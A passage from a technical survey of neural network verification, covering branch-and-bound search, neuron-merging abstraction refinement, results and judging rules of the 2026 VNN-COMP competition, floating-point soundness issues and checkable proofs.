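One version of BMiner fixes several phases at once and tests depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If depth 16 fails and depth 32 succeeds, it repeatedly halves the range between them, testing 24, 20, 18 and 19, for a total of 11 bounds. Another version extrapolates from the bounds already computed. If the bound misses the threshold by 10 at the start and by 6 after four splits, it has improved by 1 per split, so BMiner tests depth 10 next. On one query, for paths of length 16 to 40, the extrapolating version needed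 6.3 bounds on average and the doubling version 11.2.

BMiner still has to handle the opposite phase of every split along the path, so it saves work within paths but does not reduce the number of paths. It also has to choose several neurons from a single set of scores, whereas ordinary branch and bound would recompute the scores after each split.

The method depends on bounds improving steadily, which α,β-CROWN does not guarantee. Its optimised slopes can leave a case with a slightly worse bound than the larger case it came from. Ren and colleagues found that on four of their five networks, the bound never worsened at any step on at least 97% of paths. On the fifth, an MNIST network with four hidden layers, the share was 72%. A worse bound can slow BMiner down but cannot lead to a false proof, because BMiner counts a case as proved only when that case's own bound is sufficient.

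Compared with α,β-CROWN, the extrapolating version reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, and the doubling version reduced it by about 4% on most of them. The extrapolating version also proved 9 more properties and found 5 more counterexamples. In the worst case, it overshot the boundary, had to go back, and took 16.7% longer. It helped little on queries where every path was short.

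These experiments ran on eight processor cores without a graphics card, so α,β-CROWN lost its main advantage. On a graphics card, the bounds that BMiner skips might have fitted into a batch with little extra computing time, so the saving could be smaller. Ren and colleagues leave a parallel version for future work. ACT, a verifier from the same university, already draws on BMiner's search and processes cases in batches on processors or graphics cards. Ladner and colleagues list other search ideas behind ACT, including early attempts at falsification and Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that balances promising branches against unexplored ones.

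## Merging neurons and refining from false counterexamples

Branch and bound divides the query into cases without changing the network. A verifier can instead shrink the network first, merging neurons so that any property it proves for the small network also holds for the original. Like NeVer, it checks each counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier uses it to decide which neurons to separate again.

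*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, by Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, applies counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) to a network's neurons. Later papers call the tool CEGAR-NN.

### Merging so that the output can only grow

CEGAR-NN assumes a single output y and a property of the form y ≤ c. Adding a few neurons can convert most other properties to this form. The merged network's output must never be lower than the original's, so that if the merged output stays at or below c, the original output does too.

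To guarantee this, the tool needs every hidden neuron to belong to one of four classes, defined by whether its outgoing weights are all positive or all negative and whether raising its value always raises or always lowers the network's output. Few neurons in a trained network fit one of these classes, so the tool works backwards from the output and replaces each neuron with up to four copies. The copies have the same incoming weights, but each keeps only the outgoing weights that fit its class. This does not change the network's output, but it can increase the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network to 1,200.

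The tool can then merge two neurons of the same class and layer:

- Each incoming weight becomes the larger of the two original weights if raising the neurons raises the output, and the smaller one otherwise.
- Each outgoing weight becomes the sum of the two original weights.

The paper's own example has three neurons of one class:

v1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), v2 = ReLU(4·x1 − x2), v3 = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2).

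The outgoing weights of v1 and v2 add up to 8, and v3 has an outgoing weight of 4. Merging v1 and v2 gives 8·ReLU(4·x1 − x2), and adding v3 to the group gives y = 12·ReLU(4·x1 − x2).

Suppose the solver returns the spurious counterexample (1, 0). On this input, the original neurons v1, v2 and v3 output 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron outputs 4. The tool scores each original neuron by multiplying its output error by the largest change in any of its incoming weights. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9 for v1, 0 for v2 and 2 × 2 = 4 for v3, so the tool separates v1 and leaves the other two merged. The remaining error in y on this input is 8, all from v3. The score ignores outgoing weights, so it does not always pick the neuron that causes most of the error.

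### Soundness and termination

When two neurons whose increase raises the output are merged, the new neuron takes the larger of their incoming weights from each input. If the inputs are never negative, its weighted input is at least as large as that of either original neuron, and the ReLU preserves this order. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the original ones, so merging has the same effect on the next layer as raising both neurons to a common higher value. Because raising these neurons raises the network's output, merging them cannot lower it. The same argument with the signs reversed covers neurons whose increase lowers the output.

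An unsat answer for the merged network therefore carries over to the original. The tool reports sat only after checking that the counterexample holds on the original network. The loop also ends, because each refinement separates a neuron and the tool never merges neurons again. At worst, it returns to the original network, which has no spurious counterexamples. If the solver used in each round is sound and complete, so is the whole loop.

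The condition on incoming values matters in the first hidden layer, because a network's inputs can be negative. Applied directly to the example network, the merging rule gives 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). This is 0 at (1, −1), where the real output is 2, so on a small box around that corner a solver would "prove" that y stays below 1. One remedy is to replace x2 by t = x2 + 1, which is never negative. (The weights of x1 already agree, so its sign does not matter.) The neurons become ReLU(x1 + t − 1) and ReLU(x1 − t + 1), and merging them with the larger bias gives

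2·ReLU(x1 + t + 1) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2).

This network is a sound over-approximation, but its output reaches 8 at (1, 1), twice the interval bound. It is therefore too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, and the only possible refinement restores the original network.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz ran Marabou with and without merging, with a limit of 20 hours per query. The medians cover only the queries that both versions solved.

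| Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou | Median time, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on ACAS Xu rules | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on local robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Merging helped greatly on the rules, but on the robustness queries it sped up the easy cases and left 88 more queries unsolved. These queries concerned inputs for which the best advisory was ahead by a wide margin, so a crude network was often enough to answer them. When it was not, repeated refinement probably took longer than solving the original query would have.

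The abstract networks that sufficed to answer the robustness queries averaged 104 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals (counting inputs and outputs). For the rules, they averaged 385, more than the originals. These larger networks were still easier to verify, presumably because many neurons remained merged.

The tool works best when it starts with as few neurons as possible, at most four per layer. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz had expected better results from a cautious version that stops merging once the property fails on a sampled input, but it was almost always slower.

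### Freezing neurons as well as merging them

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reduced the network's initial growth. Its tool, NARv, sorts neurons into only two classes, according to whether increasing a neuron's value raises or lowers the output, so the network at most doubles in size.

NARv can also freeze a neuron by replacing it with its upper bound if raising the neuron raises the output, and with its lower bound otherwise. The tool then adds this constant's contribution to the next layer's biases and deletes the neuron. Freezing can be more accurate than merging two very different neurons. In one small example, the original network outputs 5 at input (1, 1), the merged network outputs 15, and the network with a frozen neuron outputs 7.

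Refinement has to undo these steps in a suitable order, because merging neurons in adjacent layers gives different weights depending on which layer is merged first. Suppose two neurons feed two others, with weights 1 and 0 from the first neuron and 0 and 1 from the second. Merging the earlier pair first adds the weights to get 1 and 1, and merging the later pair then takes the larger, which is 1. In the opposite order, merging the later pair takes the larger weight from each earlier neuron, which is 1 in both cases, and merging the earlier pair then adds them to get 2. NARv therefore records which steps depend on which.

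The next table shows average times for 25 robustness queries at each size of input change, on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each query had a ten-hour limit. Planet solved all 25 queries in every row, with or without NARv.

| Change per pixel | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 s (25 solved) | 100 s (25) | 366 s | 119 s |
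| 0.03 | 7,085 s (22) | 972 s (25) | 1,182 s | 260 s |
| 0.04 | 17,063 s (15) | 2,458 s (25) | 1,143 s | 454 s |
| 0.05 | 28,465 s (7) | 8,057 s (20) | 1,276 s | 586 s |

NARv reduced running time most at a change of 0.03, by 86.3% with Marabou and 78.0% with Planet. At 0.02, where Marabou alone needed only a minute, NARv made it slower. The choice of solver mattered at least as much as merging. At 0.05, Planet alone solved every query in a fraction of the time that Marabou needed with NARv. On a CIFAR-10 network, Marabou did better, solving 16 of 48 queries alone while Planet solved 1. With NARv, Marabou solved 34 and Planet 21.

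On ACAS Xu, with input changes of up to 0.04 and a one-hour limit, NARv solved 886 of 900 robustness queries, while CEGAR-NN solved 233 when merging neurons as far as possible. When the tools succeeded, NARv's networks had 229 hidden neurons on average and CEGAR-NN's had 684, more than twice the 300 in the original network.

### Reusing work between rounds

CEGAR-NN verifies each refined network from scratch. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) reuses some information from earlier networks. Suppose the solver finds no counterexample with a merged neuron active, and refinement then splits that neuron into two. If both parts were active, the merged neuron would have been active too, so the solver can skip the case where both are active. This extends clause learning from a single search to successive networks. The clause holds only when the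 solver has made matching case splits in the rest of both networks, which limits its use. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, timeouts fell from 125 to 102, and the bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, tried to avoid spurious counterexamples by raising the threshold c to offset the increase in output that merging causes. In their example, the original network computes 34·x for x between 20 and 21, the merged one computes 70·x, and the property is y ≤ 800. Bound propagation shows that the original output is at most 714 and the merged output at least 1,400, so merging adds at least 686. The property therefore holds if the merged output is at most 800 + 686 = 1,486, and its maximum is 1,470.

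But the bound of 714 already proves the property without any merging, and in general the raised threshold never proves a property that bound propagation can't. Let U be the upper bound on the original network's output and L the lower bound on the merged network's output. When L exceeds U, the new threshold is c + L − U. If U ≤ c, bound propagation has already proved the property. If U > c, the new threshold is below L, so the merged network's output exceeds it on every input and the merged query can't prove the property. The tool finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for CEGAR-NN, but bound propagation alone could have produced any proofs that the raised threshold added.

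### CNN-Abs: cutting connections

Convolutional networks allow another way to shrink the problem, because each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer before. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-Abs, which cuts the connections into the neurons of one layer. It lets those neurons take any value within precomputed bounds, then deletes any earlier neurons that no longer affect the output. If the solver returns a spurious counterexample, CNN-Abs restores some of the connections and the neurons that feed them.

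The cut network can reproduce every behavior of the original, so an unsat result for it also holds for the original. However, cutting loses the relations between neurons. In the example network, letting h1 vary freely from 0 to 2 raises the largest output from 2 to 4.

Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-Abs with Marabou on 900 robustness queries for three MNIST networks. The combination solved 1.13 times as many queries as Marabou alone and reduced the average time by 15.7% on those that both solved. The improvement was almost entirely on unsat queries, where it proved robustness, including 61 on which Marabou alone had timed out. On sat queries, CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network, and Ostrovsky and colleagues concluded that gradual refinement is ineffective.

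The spurious counterexample has little influence on this process. CNN-Abs ranks neurons by measures such as their average value on test images with the same label, not by their values on the counterexample. Performance did not change much with the choice of ranking, even when the ranking was random.

### DeepSRGR: learning from a whole region

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, leave the network whole and refine the bounds on its neurons. Their tool, DeepSRGR, does not need a concrete counterexample. It starts with DeepPoly and, if that fails, proceeds as follows for each label that might beat the correct one:

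1. Combine DeepPoly's linear constraints with the negated property. Any real counterexample must lie in the resulting region.
2. If a linear program shows that the region is empty, rule out the label.
3. Otherwise, use linear programs to find the smallest and largest value of each input and unstable neuron within the region.
4. Run DeepPoly again with these limits, and repeat up to a fixed number of rounds.

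The paper's example has inputs between −1 and 1 and outputs

y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5).

The property is y2 > y1. The second neuron is always active, and the first has a weighted input between −2 and 2, so DeepPoly uses y1 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. This gives

y2 − y1 ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5 ≥ −0.5,

which does not prove the property. A counterexample would need y2 − y1 ≤ 0, and therefore x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3. Within the input square, this forces x1 to be at most 0 and x2 at most −2/3. The weighted input x1 − x2 must then lie between −1/3 and 1. With these limits, the upper line becomes y1 ≤ 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.25, and DeepPoly's lower bound on y2 − y1 rises to 0.25. No counterexample can exist.

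On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, DeepPoly proved 72 of the 200 robustness properties and DeepSRGR proved 127. The linear programs were slow, with average times ranging from 13 minutes to two and a half hours per image on a server running up to 96 processes. One image took 17 hours. More rounds rarely helped. On one network, DeepSRGR proved 2 of 15 remaining properties when the limit was raised from 5 to 20 rounds, and no more when it was raised to 50. DeepSRGR also ignores rounding errors, so its proofs are sound only in exact arithmetic.

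### Why branch and bound stayed ahead

The experiments with merging used Marabou or Planet, which can spend a long time on each case and so benefit from a smaller network. Liu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test NARv with solvers based on abstract interpretation. Bound propagation takes so little time per case that reducing the number of cases matters more than speeding up each one. Merging tends to increase that number because it loosens the bounds.

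Refinement also wastes more work than splitting by branch and bound, which keeps the cases it has already proved. Separating merged neurons changes the network for the entire input set, so the solver must repeat most of its search.

There is also little evidence that spurious counterexamples are a good guide to refinement. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) tested the idea in NeVer2, NeVer's successor, which uses star sets and can treat selected neurons exactly. Every version tested treated six neurons exactly. The version that chose the neurons with the largest triangle relaxations proved all nine ACAS Xu properties. Two versions that also considered each neuron's relevance to a spurious counterexample succeeded in only 58 and 55 of 90 runs (ten per property). Demarchi and Guidotti suggest that the relevance scores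 did not account for how refining one layer changes the relaxations in the next.

The leading verifiers in the 2026 competition rely mainly on bound propagation and branch and bound. DeepSRGR's central idea, tightening bounds with the negated property, also appears in α,β-CROWN's Clip-and-Verify.

Some tools merge neurons by similarity instead of by class. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons whose outputs are close on a data set and keeps one as the representative. The smaller network may output less than the original on other inputs, so a proof also needs a bound on the difference. A method in CORA merges neurons with similar bounds and adds intervals to cover the error. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this method to build proofs about the original network from proofs about the merged one.

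## What current verifiers solve, and whether their answers are correct

The best public evidence of what verifiers can do comes from the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. Its organisers have run tools on the same queries since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report the results for 2026, when thirteen tools took part.

### Rules and results

Tool developers and outside groups propose the benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related queries whose time limits normally add up to at most six hours. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it, and the rest go into an extended track. Each team chooses one of three rented machines of equal cost, and the organisers run the tool on it.

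A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and they count a negative total as 0. Faster answers earn no extra points. The regular track had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

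| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Queries settled | Answers judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 7 | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
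| n2v | – | 8 | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 10 | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 13 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries and had the top score, alone or jointly, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. The percentage flatters it a little. Almost a third of the queries come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without safeNLP, the share is 91%.

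Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored within 3% of α,β-CROWN, which builds on a series of papers going back to 2018. Vibecheck mostly combines published techniques, although its developers think its branch-and-bound solver may be new. Many of the benchmarks had been public for years, so the developers could test Vibecheck on them while building it.

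Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 competition, which used the same point system but had only 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked tools. Scores from the two years are not comparable, because each score is relative to that year's best tool. Rankings are only slightly more informative. PyRAT, for instance, placed third in both years but ran on a machine with a graphics card only in 2025. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

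Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu rules since 2017. That year, Reluplex took 109.6 hours to prove rule φ1 on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. In 2026, PyRAT proved φ1 on all 45 networks in under three seconds each, not counting start-up time. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the 116-second limit per query. Some of the speedup comes from better hardware.

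Developers know most of the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them, so a user who downloads a verifier may get weaker results. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each. The tools complemented one another. On 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, at least one of the three verifiers that use graphics cards settled 2,364, but all three settled only 1,048. For the 2,500 MNIST queries, the figures were 2,308 and 948. The tools date from 2022 or earlier, and the gap between the leaders and the rest may have changed since, but it is still worth trying more than one tool on a hard query.

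### What the network sizes mean

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the difficulty of a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
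| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |

The largest network is VGG16, but its queries let anywhere from one to all 150,528 input values change. When only one can change, the input set is a line segment, and most neurons probably keep the same phase along it. The image generators produce a road scene from five numbers: the distance to a vehicle and four values that control the surroundings. The lattice networks have two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

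The vision transformers are much smaller, with only two or three layers. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and use a simpler form of normalisation than standard transformers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The team also removed every query that an attack or simple bound propagation could settle, so the rest are harder than a random sample. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties, for changes of at most 1/255 per pixel.

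On some other benchmarks, branch and bound makes little difference. SuperSimple, which doesn't use it, settled 149 of 150 queries about malware classifiers. On a set of image classifiers proposed by the CORA team, it settled 147 of 180, compared with 152 for the best tools. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of those 45 queries.

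SafeNLP is the regular benchmark closest to language models, but its proofs don't cover the language model itself. A pretrained model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. The benchmark has two of these small networks, one that detects questions about whether a chatbot is human and one that detects medical queries. For each sentence, the developers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier checks whether the small network gives every point in the box the right label.

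The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample here is a point in the box, and the language model may not map any sentence to it. A proof covers only the rewordings whose points fall inside the box. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on large GPT models in *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, but the regular track had no benchmark with such models.

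### The cost of the last few per cent

Certified training makes networks easier to prove robust but usually somewhat less accurate. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, only 5% of the 60,000 queries (2,994) timed out, but those alone took about 35 days of computing.

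They can also make it hard to tell which of two networks is better. The next table compares two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible range of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The wide network looks six percentage points less robust, but it could be more robust if most of its unsettled images are safe. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a bottleneck for research on certified training, and this comparison is an example of the problem.

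The competition used 60 of these queries, 18 of which had timed out in Kaulen's test. α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

Memory also limits verifiers, because bound propagation usually keeps a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on one graphics card. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured CROWN's memory use on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has about a billion weights. Usage peaked at 26.8 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes on the card that most competition entrants used.

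They tried two ways of dividing the data between two cards. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients halved peak memory, but it forced the verifier to use interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons, which made the bounds far looser in deep networks. In the other method, each card stores half the weights and fetches the rest of a layer's weights only when it needs them. This gave exactly the same bounds as a single card and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. It helps less during branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for each neuron take up more memory than the weights.

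### How the competition judges answers

For most queries, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the tool that reported a proof (an "unsat" answer) loses 150 points. An unsat answer therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Under this rule, tools can earn credit for answers that no tool has proved. SobolBox samples inputs, searches from the most promising ones for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports unsat if the extremes it finds satisfy the property. Its developer acknowledges that these unsat answers are unsound, but SobolBox received credit for 204 of them and full marks on two benchmarks.

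The results on vision transformers show how much may depend on the rule. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, which lost 38.5 points as a result. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition would have had difficulty catching a mistake, because the benchmark's creators had removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. There is some reason for caution, because ACT proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and received ten penalties on two other benchmarks.

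Two benchmarks in the regular track address this problem. One encodes 3-SAT formulas with known answers as networks; half of the formulas are satisfiable. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples deliberately placed where the usual gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find them. Because the answers to these queries are known, a verifier's false claim of a proof can be detected.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Answers judged wrong |
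|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled six more of the 60 SoundnessBench queries than Vibecheck but scored lower because of its one penalty. Its developers also created the benchmark, so its success in finding the planted counterexamples is weak evidence of how well it would find others. PyRAT and CORA missed most or all of them but made no false claims, which is what a sound verifier should do when it fails.

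In 2026 the organisers still relied on a competitor to produce each counterexample when judging the tools. They did not use the known answers, but they plan to explore doing so.

### What the wrong answers were

The organisers counted 1,135 wrong answers on the regular track. Some were false proofs. Others were sat answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, and these are much less dangerous because running the network exposes the error. Agate gave 955 of the wrong answers, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processed them. The published counts do not separate the two kinds of error for the other tools.

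The penalties affected the ranking. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP, which reduced its score there to 0. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86 queries, it would have scored 89 on that benchmark and finished just ahead of PyRAT, in third place.

Disagreements are useful to developers, because at least one of the tools must have a bug. Elsaleh and Katz (2023), in *DelBugV*, collected queries on which verifiers had contradicted each other at the 2021 competition. Such a query may involve thousands of neurons, which makes the fault hard to locate. Their program shrinks the network step by step:

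1. Run the network on the counterexample that one of the verifiers returned.
2. Choose a layer and fix each of its ReLUs in the phase it has on that input. The layer is now linear, so merge it with the next one.
3. Run both verifiers on the smaller network.
4. Keep the change if they still disagree. Otherwise, undo it and try another.

The program also simplifies networks in other ways. On average, it made the queries 96.8% smaller, and some of the reduced networks had only a handful of neurons. This method finds bugs only where a second verifier gives a different answer. ACT includes a check that doesn't need a second verifier. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the neurons' values with the computed bounds, since any value outside its bounds reveals an error.

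### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without bugs can prove something that is false of the deployed network, because the proof is usually about exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation. The 32-bit format has about seven significant decimal digits, and just above 16,777,216 (2^24) it can represent only even numbers.

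Consider the network

h = ReLU(16,777,216 + x1 + x2), y = h − 16,777,216,

with both inputs between 0.9 and 1. In real arithmetic y = x1 + x2, which is at least 1.8, so a verifier can easily prove y ≥ 1.5. The rounded result depends on the order of the additions, as the input (1, 1) shows:

| Calculation | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 16,777,218 | 2 |
| Add x1 to the constant, then x2 | 16,777,216 | 0 |
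| Add x1 and x2 first, then the constant | 16,777,218 | 2 |

In the second row, 16,777,217 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds down to 16,777,216. The same happens when x2 is added. For every input in the box, this order gives y = 0, which violates the proved property, while the other order gives y = 2, which satisfies it. The order of additions often depends on the hardware and the software library, so two machines could run the same network file and produce different outputs.

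Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, so rounding usually matters only when a property holds by a very small margin. But an attacker could add neurons with such constants on purpose. The neuron ReLU(1.5 − y) is always 0 on this box in real arithmetic, but it outputs 1.5 in floating-point arithmetic with the first order of additions. If the attacker connected it to the rest of a network with a large weight, a proof over real numbers would not reveal the effect.

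ReluVal rounds its own bounds outwards, which protects its proof about the real-number network from errors in the verifier's arithmetic. To cover the deployed network, a verifier must also allow for rounding in each of the network's own operations. ReluVal's symbolic formulas would cancel the large constant and leave y = x1 + x2, and the proof would still succeed after the lower limit of 1.8 was rounded down slightly. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not extend this claim to graphics cards.

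VNN-LIB 2.0, which Roy and colleagues published in 2026, requires each input and output to have a number type, such as 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. It also defines what a query means mathematically. Roy and colleagues show how to define a version for real numbers, and they wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program for computer-checked mathematics, to confirm that it is consistent.

The new format also allows a single query to refer to several networks, or several copies of one network. Previously, users had to merge them into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in the new format as well as the old one, and most tools could read most of them.

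VNN-LIB refers to networks stored in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group started on one for part of the format in 2024 but had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues published. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore allows a definition to be added later, and until one is, the exact floating-point meaning of a query is unspecified.

### A stricter check for counterexamples

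Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, which could turn an unsat query into a sat one. The example network, for instance, cannot reach y = 2.0001, because its maximum on the square is 2. But if x1 may exceed its limit by 0.0001, the input (1.0001, 0) gives 2.0002. One tool could then prove that y stays below 2.0001 while another reported this input as a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

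For 2026, the organisers, including Ladner and colleagues, required a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They computed the output with a fixed version of the standard software for running ONNX networks. If the output also meets its constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

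Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and this seems to have happened in an extended-track benchmark with 50 queries about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and found 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so they must have contradicted α,β-CROWN on at least one query, yet none of the three tools was penalised.

The organisers acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so a borderline counterexample might fail on another machine. The rule makes the judgement reproducible but cannot determine which answer is correct in real arithmetic.

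### Proofs that another program can check

A sat answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. For an unsat answer, users normally have to trust the verifier's code. Some verifiers now produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Marabou has had a version that does this since 2022.

Marabou's proof is a tree that records how the solver split the query into cases. At each leaf, the solver has found a contradiction between linear constraints. Farkas' lemma guarantees that each contradiction has a certificate, which is a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 0.5.

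When a verifier checks whether the example network can reach y = 2.5, one leaf has both neurons active. The constraints there include y = h1 + h2, h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5. Adding the three equations gives y = 2·x1. Doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The certificate contains only the multipliers, which are 1 for each equation, 2 for the limit on x1 and 1 for the limit on y.

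To check the whole proof, a program needs to do three things:

1. Confirm that every split covers both phases of a neuron, so that no case is missing.
2. Confirm each limit that the solver deduced along the way. In another leaf, for example, the proof uses h2 ≤ 2, which follows from z2 ≤ 2.
3. Multiply and add the constraints in each leaf, and confirm that the result is impossible.

The checker does not have to search, choose neurons or optimise bounds, which are the tasks that most of a verifier's complicated code handles. It can also use exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. It would not matter who or what wrote the verifier, which is useful now that an AI-written tool is in second place. However, a checked proof still applies only to the network in real arithmetic, so the false guarantee about the network with the constant 16,777,216 would pass every step.

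*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* describes two drawbacks of producing proofs. The proofs can be very large, since their size depends on the number of splits, and storing them takes a lot of memory. The solver also runs more slowly because it has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format does not support.

The 2017 ACAS Xu results give an idea of how large these proofs can be. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network to prove φ1, so a proof tree for that search would have about 37,000 leaves. With one multiplier per leaf for each of the network's 305 weighted sums, the proof for one network could contain about 11 million numbers, not counting deduced bounds. A solver that needs fewer splits produces a smaller proof.

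The 2025 paper proposes to shrink the proof by first merging neurons with CORA, so that intervals stand in for the removed ones. The method then works as follows:

1. Verify the smaller network with any fast verifier, without producing a proof.
2. If the answer is unsat, run Marabou on the smaller network to produce a proof.
3. Prove separately that the smaller network allows every output of the original one.
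4. If the counterexample is spurious, or if either proof fails, restore some neurons and start again.

The proof in step 3 mainly has to show that each removed neuron stays within its interval, which requires only interval arithmetic. Together, the two proofs show that the property holds for the original network. The network in step 2 is not an ordinary one, because it has intervals in place of some constants, so the paper gives a translation that Marabou can handle. According to the paper, the combined proof should be considerably smaller than a direct one, but it leaves the implementation and measurements to future work.

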